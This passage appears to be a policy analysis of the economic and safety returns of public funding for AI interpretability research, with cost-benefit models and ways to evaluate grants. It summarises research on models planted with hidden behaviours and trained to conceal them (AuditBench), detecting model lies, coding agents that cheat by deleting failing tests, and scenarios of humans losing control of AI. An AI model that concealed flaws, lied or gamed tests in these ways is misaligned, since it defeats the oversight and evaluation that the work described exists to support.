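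Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied places and industries that won NASA contracts during the race to the moon. They found that manufacturing output and employment rose there and stayed higher, but found no lasting local gain in productivity. The knowledge may have spread across the country, which a local comparison would not detect. The result is still a reason for some caution about the economy-wide estimates, which depend heavily on NASA.

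Tania Babina and colleagues (2023) studied what happened at 22 universities when federal funding for a researcher's subject fell sharply. The researchers published less, especially highly cited work, and fewer high-tech companies came out of their laboratories. The researchers produced more patents, but other inventors cited these less. Private funders had replaced some of the federal money, and their incentives were different. If Congress made the proposed cuts to NSF, companies might similarly pay for some of the lost interpretability research while steering it towards results they could own.

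Patents would be a poor measure of most interpretability programmes. AI Forge wants its teams to give their methods away, so a very successful project might produce no patents.

### How far the results apply to interpretability

A government deciding whether to start a programme needs to know what the next dollar would return, and this may differ from the average. The best projects may already have money, or several teams may end up making the same discovery. Jones and Summers estimate the return on the next dollar as:

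marginal return = average return × σ / (1 + (σ − θ) × g / r)

The first new term, σ, measures how strongly discoveries respond to extra research effort at any one time. The second, θ, describes how past discoveries affect later ones. θ is higher when past discoveries make new ones easier and negative when the easy ideas are running out. With σ at 0.9 and θ at 0, the next dollar returns about $9.0, compared with the average of $13.3. With σ at 0.23 and θ at 0.75, it returns $3.7. Under these pessimistic assumptions, doubling the research effort would increase discoveries by only 17%.

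Fieldhouse and Mertens's figures are less affected by this problem because they come from actual changes in funding. Campbell and colleagues also found no strong evidence that the return falls as spending rises, at least for increases of up to $30 billion a year.

An extra $20 million is about 0.02% of annual federal spending on nondefence research, but it could increase spending on interpretability by a fifth. A fifth more work would lead to 18% more discoveries if σ is 0.9, but only 4% more if σ is 0.23. In the first case, the programme might do nearly as well as existing research. These values of σ describe the whole economy and may not fit interpretability, but a shortage of experienced supervisors would bring the result closer to the lower figure.

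Luck also has more influence on the result in a small field. Suppose that one research project in 20 returns $71.40 per dollar and the others return nothing, which gives the average of $3.57. A government that funds thousands of projects can expect something close to that average. If AI Forge funded six, there would be a 74% chance that none returned anything. Neither six failures nor one success would prove whether the programme had been worth funding.

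Jones and Summers suggest using the average return anyway, because investors and research agencies are bad at predicting which projects will succeed, so the next project they fund may not be much worse than those they have already funded. The average is a sensible starting point when little else is known about a field. But the disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, and the shortage of evidence that opacity is what holds back AI adoption, are reasons to expect a lower economic return from interpretability research than from public research in general.

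The long delays are a problem for interpretability research. Campbell and colleagues expect each dollar borrowed to fund research to add $3.57 to output over 30 years, but only 48 cents of that in the first ten. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives extra weight to results within two to five years because it thinks powerful AI may arrive soon. If it does, a grant that follows the usual timetable would produce results too late to make the first such systems safer.

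Interpretability research may produce returns sooner than medical or space research, since a developer can download a new method the day it appears. Jones and Summers think three to six years is a reasonable delay between initial spending and peak sales for business research, compared with about 20 years for academic research. But interpretability methods can also go out of use quickly. If interpretability research initially adds as much to output as other public research but loses 50% of its value each year instead of 16%, the benefit per dollar falls from $7.43 to $1.71 / (0.07 + 0.50), or $3.00.

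That may be too pessimistic, because an abandoned method can still lead to a better one. Campbell and colleagues estimate that knowledge loses about 7% of its value to the whole economy each year, based on how quickly inventors stop citing old patents. In interpretability, Alain and Bengio's simple classifiers were still useful almost ten years later. Basic findings and trained people probably keep their value longer than software built for one generation of models.

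An interpretability programme could return considerably less than the average research programme and still be worth funding on economic grounds. If ordinary nondefence research adds $3.57 to output per dollar spent, interpretability research would need to be 28% as productive to add a dollar for each dollar spent. On the CBO's lower estimate of $1.98, it would need to be 51% as productive. A programme that mostly paid for work companies were about to do anyway could easily miss either target, so whether public funding leads to additional research matters more here than the exact size of the historical return.

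Productivity statistics would also omit most of the safety return. If an interpretability tool prevented an AI system from shutting down a power grid, factories would keep producing as usual, and the statistics would show no improvement. Medical research has a similar problem, because national output does not include the value of a longer life. When Jones and Summers add rough values for better health, their estimate of the return on all research rises by 19% to 139%, depending on the assumptions. No comparable adjustment exists for AI safety, and making one would require putting a value on avoided catastrophe.

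The missing harms could matter just as much. If the damage in the first section's example of a capability spillover did not occur, the productivity figures would include the $26 million in economic benefits but not the $30 million in expected damage, and the project would look like a success.

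## Putting a money value on reduced risk

Officials put a money value on a lower risk of death when they decide whether to require safer cars or cleaner air. The same method gives a break-even point for an interpretability programme, but that point depends on effects that nobody has measured.

### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

The method starts from the value of a statistical life, about $10 million in the United States. American agencies derive it mainly from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each want $1,000 more to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

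*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), applies this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. The average American produces about $85,000 a year. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of national output a year to remove it. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed around 0.3% of people, though Jones doesn't assume this was the right amount.

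Spending may remove only part of the risk, so Jones's formula includes how well it works:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk itself. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. It is about 180, which is $10 million divided by $56,000. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its output. In slides for a July 2025 meeting, Jones got the same 1.8% with η ten times higher and δ ten times lower. Neither pair of values comes from evidence about what safety spending has achieved.

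Jones's full model lets each extra dollar do less than the one before. These are its main assumptions:

| Assumption | Central value | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a whole year's output would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
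| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the central values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of output a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. It was zero in another 33.1%, because the risk was too low or the spending too ineffective. These results count only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises optimal spending under the central values to 29.5%.

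One percent of American output is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The model's recommended spending looks too high by its own value of life. The model appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at that value of life.

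Spending 1% of output for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. To be worthwhile, it would have to lower the risk by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. With Jones's central values, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points. Spending 1% is therefore justified only if the risk is larger or safety work is about two and a half times as effective as Jones's central assumption. Both are possible. In one large survey, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for the risk, depending on the question.

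Jones's paper covers AI risk in general, so the money could go to interpretability, other safety research or better defences against engineered viruses. It assumes the effectiveness of that spending, and his slides list the evidence for it as an open question. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work also assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them.

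### The break-even point for a $100 million programme

The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the break-even point for a $100 million interpretability programme is:

$100 million / $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 3 in 100 million

The programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by about three in 100 million. This would save ten American lives on average, the same return as a $100 million road-safety scheme that prevents ten deaths. The programme would need to remove about three millionths of the danger if AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, or 3% of it if the chance is one in a million.

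The threshold rises if much of the work would have happened anyway. If only a fifth of it depends on the grant, the funded work as a whole must lower the risk by about 15 in 100 million for the grant itself to lower it by 3 in 100 million. Delay raises the threshold further. At a discount rate of 7%, a benefit that arrives after ten years must be almost twice as large, so the funded work must lower the risk by about 29 in 100 million.

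Jones's central values imply that $100 million of general safety spending would lower the risk by about 1 in 100 million, which would not be enough to justify the spending. But he fitted his curve to a guess about what spending a whole year's national output would achieve, so the curve is a poor guide to the effect of the first $100 million in a field of a few hundred people.

The research could also raise the risk by helping developers build dangerous models sooner. With this included, the programme's net value is:

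net value = $3.4 quadrillion × a × (r − q) − $100 million

The additional share of the work is a. If all of the work were additional, r is how much it would lower the risk through better safety, and q is how much it would raise the risk through capability spillovers. Suppose a is one fifth and r is 50 in 100 million. The result then depends on q:

| Risk added by spillovers (q) | Value of the change in risk | Net value of the programme |
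|---|---|---|
| None | $340 million | $240 million |
| 20 in 100 million | $204 million | $104 million |
| 40 in 100 million | $68 million | −$32 million |
| 60 in 100 million | −$68 million | −$168 million |

The programme starts to lose money when q passes about 35 in 100 million. Above 50 in 100 million, it would do harm even if the research were free. Cases such as the H3 language model suggest that q is above zero, but nobody has measured it. The formula also leaves out productivity gains, which the same spillovers might increase.

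If the research has large effects, its cost hardly matters. Suppose it lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 through better safety but raises it by 2 in 10,000 through spillovers. If a fifth of the work would not have happened without public funding, the expected harm is $68 billion, hundreds of times the $100 million the government spent. A funder in this position should worry much more about which projects to support than about how much to spend.

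### Choosing between kinds of safety work

Such a low threshold is a good reason to spend something on reducing AI risk, but many other projects would meet it too. Suppose $100 million spent on interpretability lowers the risk by 10 in 100 million, while the same sum spent on keeping AI systems within their operators' limits lowers it by 50 in 100 million. The first is worth $340 million and the second $1.7 billion. Both easily meet the threshold, but a government with only $100 million to spend should choose the second. Because the value of a life is the same in both calculations, the ranking depends on how much each kind of work reduces risk.

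Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case for a much larger package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion.

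The recommended measures include interpretability research, but AI safety and governance together account for at most $10 billion of the listed costs, about 3% of the total. Most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. The whole package could therefore pass the test even if its interpretability research achieved nothing.

### Tiny probabilities and huge values

Many people distrust a calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous value. An interpretability programme that only just breaks even on such a calculation has a 99.999997% chance of saving nobody, whereas a road-safety scheme expected to prevent ten deaths would save about ten people.

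*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses the example of a dying woman to show where this kind of reasoning can lead. She has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years at slightly worse odds. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces her chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life, and she dies that night.

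Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to judge trade-offs between the size of a gain and its probability, all unattractive. Under a reckless theory, one should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. Under a timid theory, one may refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third way is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

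Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This would rule out the interpretability programme. But *How to discount small probabilities* (2022) describes a game with so many possible prizes that each one is too unlikely to count, even though the game is clearly worth playing. Similarly, a thousand safety projects that each lower the risk by 3 in 100 million would together lower it by 3 in 100,000, yet a funder who applied Monton's rule to each project separately would reject them all.

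*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) suggests that people can stop using the mathematics when huge values lead to absurd results. The best-known examples of such values come from counting future people. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who starts from an estimate of 10^52 future lives. Bostrom calculates that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth many times more than saving a billion people. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use this argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices that voters would refuse.

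The $100 million example avoids the worst of this problem because it counts only Americans alive today. The total at stake can't exceed $3.4 quadrillion, so a programme that lowered the risk by one in a trillion would be worth only $3,400. The probability of disaster may not be tiny either, even though one modest programme makes only a tiny difference to it.

Another objection is that the $10 million figure may not apply to such small risks, because people don't pay for safety in exact proportion to the danger. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which discusses fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, reports that the judge Richard Posner valued a life at $50,000 for a risk that small. At that value, the break-even point for the interpretability programme would be about 6 in a million, 200 times higher. *The Black Hole Case* replies that a life doesn't become less valuable because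 the chance of losing it is low, and that cost-benefit analysis is useful partly because it protects decisions from such inconsistencies. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* would lower the threshold instead. It argues that one disaster that kills many people is at least as bad for society as the same number of separate deaths, and possibly worse.

The practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody can tell a programme that lowers the risk by 3 in 100 million from one that does nothing, so a supporter can choose a number that gives the desired result. One way to limit this is to build the number from steps that people can argue about. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and a tenth of that danger comes from hidden faults that researchers could find inside a model. Suppose also that the programme has a 1% chance of producing a better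 way to find them, and that a developer would have a 10% chance of acting on the warning in time. Multiplying these gives a reduction of one in a million, more than 30 times the break-even point.

If each of the last three figures were ten times lower, the reduction would be one in a billion and the programme would fail. But evidence can make some of these steps more or less plausible. For instance, no one has announced a delay because of such a warning, which is a reason to keep the last figure low.

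### Why early safety work can count for more

The value of a new method also depends on how much risk remains when developers get it. Suppose a method removes one part in 100,000 of all later AI risk. If there is still a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, the method is worth $340 million. If developers get it after half of that risk has passed, it is worth $170 million. After three quarters has passed, it is worth $85 million, which is less than the cost of a $100 million programme to invent it.

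A model in Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety research in this way, as a stock of knowledge that lowers every later risk. It does not cover public grants. It concerns how one AI laboratory should divide its computing between making models more powerful, making them safer and serving customers. The central equation is:

λ = D × e^(−S)

λ is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet, D is what that chance would be without any safety knowledge, and S is the stock of knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger in every month that follows. Part of D comes from having powerful models in use, so it builds up with time. The rest comes from each step to a more powerful model, however long the step takes. If H is the sum of the monthly dangers over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

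Suppose the danger adds up to 0.1 in the first six months, 0.3 in the next six and 0.6 in the last six. With no new knowledge, the total, H, is 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 63%. A discovery that halves later danger would lower this chance to 39% if it came at the start, but only to 50% if it came after a year.

Gan's main scenario covers 18 months, from the arrival of AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The laboratory begins with 5% of its computing in safety research, and the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI is 75%. If the laboratory diverts computing from customers to raise the safety share to 14.8% throughout, the chance falls to 57.7%. If it concentrates the extra safety work near the beginning, at the same total cost to customers, the chance falls to 51.0%. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of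 the computing in safety research and returns to 5% by the time the models are halfway to the final level.

The gain comes partly from early knowledge, which protects against more of the danger. Customers also lose less when the laboratory diverts resources at the start, because it has less computing and weaker models then.

In Gan's model, safety researchers' productivity would have to more than triple during the period for late work to matter more relative to serving customers. That might happen in interpretability if researchers could study the most dangerous faults only in the most powerful models. Early knowledge may also go out of date, which the main scenario ignores. In a variant where early knowledge loses half its protective effect by the end of the period, raising the safety share to 14.5% lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points, compared with 17 in the main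 scenario.

The productivity of safety research makes a larger difference. If it produces knowledge at a quarter of the assumed rate, the chance of catastrophe is 97.9% without the extra safety work, and the same extra work lowers it only to 96.8%. If safety research produces no knowledge at all, moving computing power to it from capability research increases the risk, because slower progress exposes people for longer to models that are already dangerous.

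Gan also considers a variant in which safety work makes models more powerful. Each unit of computing spent on safety advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. With the safety share at 14.5%, the chance of catastrophe is 58.7%, compared with 58.1% without this spillover. But customers also get better models sooner, so the same safety work costs them less. A regulator who knew this could require more safety work, which would lower the chance of catastrophe by a further 5.4 percentage points.

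This result is less reassuring for a public programme. Gan's model has one laboratory and represents its rivals as a deadline, so they never learn from the laboratory's discoveries. If a government pays for a method and requires its inventors to publish it, every developer, including those that do very little safety work, can use it to build stronger models.

The probabilities in the model are assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Concentrating safety work early lowers a starting chance of 25% to 13.8%, and one of 5% to 2.6%. The assumed benefit of extra computing is no better established. In the model, half of what the laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, and doubling safety's share of computing from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A grant that trains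 students or pays for independent tests might have a larger or smaller effect.

Under some proposals, regulators would promise both to cap risk and to limit how long they delay new models. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan shows that a regulator can guarantee both only if it knows the minimum that safety research is likely to achieve. Stronger evidence about how productive that research is would also reduce what customers have to give up.

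## How the returns of a funding programme could be measured

The previous section's estimates of reduced risk depend on guesses about what safety research achieves. A funder could replace some of these guesses with measurements by tracking each step from a grant to its effects. Suppose a university team wins $1.5 million to build a probe that detects when AI coding agents cheat by deleting failing tests. The table gives a measure for each step and one way that measure could mislead.

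| Step | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money spent, researchers hired, computing used | The team may have hired people away from other safety work |
| Papers and tools | Publications, citations, patents, downloads | A popular method may not work |
| Performance | Share of cheating caught, and false alarms | Real cheating may not resemble the test cases |
| Use | Developers and agencies running the probe | They may ignore its warnings |
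| Changed decisions | Retraining, delays or restrictions after a warning | They might have done the same without the warning |
| Fewer failures | Cases of cheating per million tasks | A better detector finds more cases, so the figure can rise |

The early steps are easy to measure but reveal little about the benefit to the public. Citations show how much other researchers discuss a method, but not whether it works. For example, the papers that found ordinary probes better than sparse autoencoders still cite the original work on autoencoders, while a developer that builds a method into its product doesn't have to cite it. Patents are even less useful as a measure for an open-licence programme such as AI Forge.

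A funder could measure changed decisions by asking the organisations that adopt a tool to record each decision before and after seeing the tool's result. A company's safety team using a probe, for example, would write down what it planned to do about an AI agent, then note whether the probe's result changed the plan. If the probe changed 3 decisions out of 50, the funder would learn more than it could from thousands of downloads. The funder would still have to check whether the changes were right, since a false alarm might delay a safe product. Companies may refuse to share such records, but government agencies could keep them for the AI systems they buy.

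Failures are closest to what the public cares about, but the raw count depends on how much people use the agents. If agents cheat 1,000 times in 10 million tasks one year and 2,000 times in 40 million the next, the rate has halved even though the count has doubled. An evaluator should also run the same detector on stored records from both years, so that a better detector doesn't make the agents look worse.

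### Why safety scores can rise without safety research

Scores on public safety benchmarks, which are standard tests given to many models, can improve simply because models have become more capable, so higher scores may not reflect the funded research. A funder might still prefer this measure because it is ready-made. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments already base important decisions about releasing models partly on benchmarks and similar tests.

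Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

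The correlation with general ability was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 82.2% for a test of everyday ethics. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Other safety problems did not go away as models improved. More capable models scored worse on avoiding telling users what they wanted to hear, with a correlation of −66.8%. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting better capabilities as progress on safety.

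A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users whatever the cause, so an improvement has value even when benchmark scores correlate highly with capability. But the funder can't take credit for all of it. If TruthfulQA scores rise by 15 points during a programme in models that use the funded method, and by 12 points in models of the same capability that don't, the method can account for at most 3 points.

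Later studies found more problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. They also examined a popular test of social bias, in which a model might be told that Maria and John go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Scores on this test agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

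Greater capability can also lower a safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. An interpretability programme can avoid both problems by testing its tools instead of the models. If investigators examine the same model with and without a new tool, the model's capability stays constant.

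### Testing whether a method finds the true cause

A tool meant to explain a model's behaviour should identify the parts of the model that cause it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to check this. One half tests whether a method can find where in the network a given concept is stored, such as the "1" carried when adding 17 and 25.

The researchers give the model that sum and record its answer, 42. They then run it on 30 + 47, which needs no carrying. In the first calculation, they replace the numbers that supposedly store the carried digit with the corresponding numbers from the second. If the method has identified the right numbers, the model should leave out the carried 1 and answer 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

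On Meta's Llama 3.1, the best method reached 65% for the carried digit. Sparse autoencoders reached 55%, slightly less than the 58% from selecting among the model's original numbers without an autoencoder. Across the whole benchmark, the autoencoders' features did no better than these original numbers.

The other half tests methods for finding the circuit that carries out a task. The benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit works normally:

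f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another. N is the whole network, C is the network with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the network with every part disrupted. If these score 6, 5 and 1, the circuit preserves (5 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 80%, of the behaviour. A circuit containing the whole network would always score 100%, so the benchmark tests each method's circuits at ten sizes, starting with 0.1% of the connections.

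Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a circuit they already knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, random guessing scored 0.44 and the best method 0.81. A slow method that measures the exact effect of each connection scored only 0.28. They suggest they may have given it too few examples, or that changing one connection at a time misses what several do together.

Researchers submit their results for marking on a private set of questions, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. But the models are small and the tasks are simple. The half of the test on concepts also leaves out every question the model gets wrong, so a method could do well without being able to explain the model's mistakes.

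### Contests with planted flaws

A blind contest comes closer to what a safety team needs. One group plants flaws in models, and others look for them without knowing what they are, as in Anthropic's auditing exercise. That exercise used one model, which is too few to compare tools, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to confess it.

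An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if at least one of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and making almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

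Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested on their own but did not help the agent, which sometimes neglected them or could not tell real clues from noise. A funder should therefore test whether investigators succeed with a tool, as well as whether its output is accurate.

Schmidt Sciences is running a contest between red and blue teams to answer a similar question: how much does access to a model's internals help in detecting its lies? Its partners are Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, the NSF-funded computing project. Their rules, *Red Team*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. The red teams collect examples of lies and honest answers and keep them secret until the contest is over. The blue teams have to build detectors that work on any kind of lie.

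Each red team can receive up to $27,000, including computing. Ten teams would cost at most $270,000, less than a fifth of the maximum AI Forge award. Schmidt Sciences also asks applicants for its interpretability grants to beat methods that don't use a model's internals, and says good results from this pilot may lead to much more funding. A government could likewise make later payments depend on a blind test, though teams would then have a strong reason to prepare for the test and neglect everything else.

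Contests must also count false alarms, because a detector that calls every answer a lie will catch every lie. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this weakness in a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. Always answering "unsafe" scored 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. On a fairer measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the same strategy scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

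### How many flaws a contest needs

Suppose an interpretability method searches for flaws in 40 models and finds 28 of them, or 70%. A cheaper method searches another 40 and finds 22, or 55%. The interpretability method is ahead by 15 percentage points, but it may have had easier flaws to find. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 40) ≈ 0.107

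The estimated difference between the two methods is 15 points, with a standard error of about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval, which covers roughly two standard errors on each side, runs from −6 to +36 points, so the cheaper method could be slightly better. If the interpretability method costs $6,000 more per model, each extra flaw it finds costs $40,000 on the central estimate and about $17,000 at the top of the interval. At the bottom of the interval, it finds no extra flaws for the additional money.

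If the true gap is 15 points, a contest of this size has only about a 29% chance of detecting it. The number of flaws each method needs for an 80% chance is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 160

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The contest would need 320 flaws altogether, eight times as many as each method had in the example.

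Testing both methods on the same flaws is much cheaper because it requires fewer flaws. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for comparing language models, since some questions are hard for all models and their difficulty then affects both scores. If the correlation between the two methods' results is 0.5, the standard error in the example falls to 7.6 points, and 80 flaws are enough instead of 320. Each method should have its own testers, so that nobody looks for a flaw they have already found.

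Testing a tool on similar flaws gives less information than testing it on unrelated ones. AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours, each planted in four ways, and a tool that finds one version may find them all. In the worst case, a funder would learn no more from 160 flaws of this kind than from 40 unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times larger.

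Even the 11 points may be too low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Testing too few models can also mislead. Wang and colleagues first found, with seven models, that those doing better on one safety benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

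### Estimating what the money caused

A probe that passes these tests may still have been a poor use of a grant, because the team might have built it anyway. An evaluator can't tell whether the grant made a difference by comparing the winners with all the losers, since better teams are more likely to win. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) studied 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected. Those with the highest average review scores later received more citations than a random selection would have. Reviewers can therefore recognise some real differences in quality, and comparing winners with all losers would wrongly attribute those differences to the grant.

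A fairer comparison is between applicants just above and just below the funding line, as in Howell's study of energy grants, because luck decides many of those cases. Wang cites an Australian study that estimated 59% of 620 funded projects would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. If narrow winners produce much better tools than narrow losers, the money is the likely reason. This method provides little evidence about the strongest applicants, who may also find it easiest to get money from a company.

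This comparison works only if the funder follows its own ranking. According to *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), NSF plans to try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of the panel might reject. Evaluators would need to know which awards came from golden tickets and exclude them.

A lottery gives stronger evidence, because chance alone decides which entrants are funded. The Swiss National Science Foundation has used one for proposals that are good but not excellent. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) suggests estimating each proposal's rank, with a margin of error, and entering the proposal in the lottery if that margin overlaps the funding line.

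The British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation instead choose by lottery among all proposals above a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that this can fund a proposal over a clearly better one. Applicants may accept lotteries more readily than officials expect. Wang reports that applicants to a New Zealand scheme that used a lottery favoured the method by about two to one.

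A funder can stagger its awards so that every chosen team gets its money, but a lottery decides which teams start first. The funder can then compare the first teams with those still waiting. This is easier to defend than turning good teams away, but it can measure only effects that appear before the later teams are funded. Teams that know money is coming may also put off work they would otherwise have done, which would make the grant appear more effective than it is.

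### What AI Forge would have to record

AI Forge could use any of these methods. After each Pitch Day, its Governing Council could fund the clearly strong teams, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among the rest. It could also choose the teams for two cycles at once and decide at random which half waits six months. Because the research challenges change between cycles, an evaluator should compare teams only with others from the same cycle.

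Losing teams may apply again and win, in which case comparing them with the winners understates the effect of a grant. Suppose that two years after a lottery, 50% of the winners and 35% of the losers have built a tool that passes an independent test, and a quarter of the losers have won a later award. Dividing the gap of 15 points by 0.75, the share of losers who never won, gives an effect of 20 points, assuming that later awards work as well as earlier ones. Without a grant, then, 30% of teams would have succeeded. Of every 50 successes among the winners, 20 happened because of the money, so additionality is 40%. That is just enough for the $100 million programme in the first section, which needed four of its ten projects to be additional.

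AI Forge probably makes too few awards for evaluators to measure this from its results alone. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 50% and 30% would require about 90 winners and 90 losers, which would take 15 years at six awards a year. Even with an unlimited number of losers, it would take about 50 winners and more than eight years. Evaluators could get an answer sooner by counting the planted flaws each tool finds, instead of recording only whether it passes, and by combining the results with those of similar programmes such as Britain's Alignment Project.

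AI Forge would have to keep the following information from its first cycle, because much of it would be hard to reconstruct later:

- every abstract and pitch, including the rejected ones, with each reviewer's score before and after discussion;
- the funding line in each cycle, the result of any lottery, and the reason for any award that did not follow the ranking;
- which rejected teams applied again, and whether they won;
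- the other money and computing that winners and losers received, and where the people they hired had worked before;
- the tools that both groups produced, with their scores on the same hidden tests;
- which developers and agencies used each tool, and what they decided after seeing its results.

When universities apply, they could agree to a few years of follow-up, whether or not they win funding. GovSignals already runs submissions, evaluation and project management on one platform, which could store most of the follow-up records. The demonstration at the end of each project is weaker evidence, because the council that sees it also chose the project and so has more reason to be generous than independent testers would.

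NSF has the staff to help measure these returns. It announced an Office of Metascience in September 2026. In *Office of Metascience*, the agency promises to evaluate its investments rigorously and publish its experiments. MeriTalk's *NSF Opens $1.5B Foundational-Research Portfolio* reports that NSF also plans to experiment with the length of awards, so it could test whether one-year projects suit interpretability. In October NSF agreed to work with UK Research and Innovation, a British public funder, on measuring the productivity and impact of research.

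### Returns that nobody can observe

Comparing the winners and losers of even a perfect grant lottery would miss some of the benefit, because the losers can use the winners' openly licensed tools. If a winning team's probe helps ten other teams, all of them improve and the gap between winners and losers shrinks. The comparison measures a grant's effect on the team that receives it, but much of the case for public funding depends on its effect on everyone else. The comparison would also miss some of the harm, since a company that uses a published method to build a more dangerous model has no reason to announce it.

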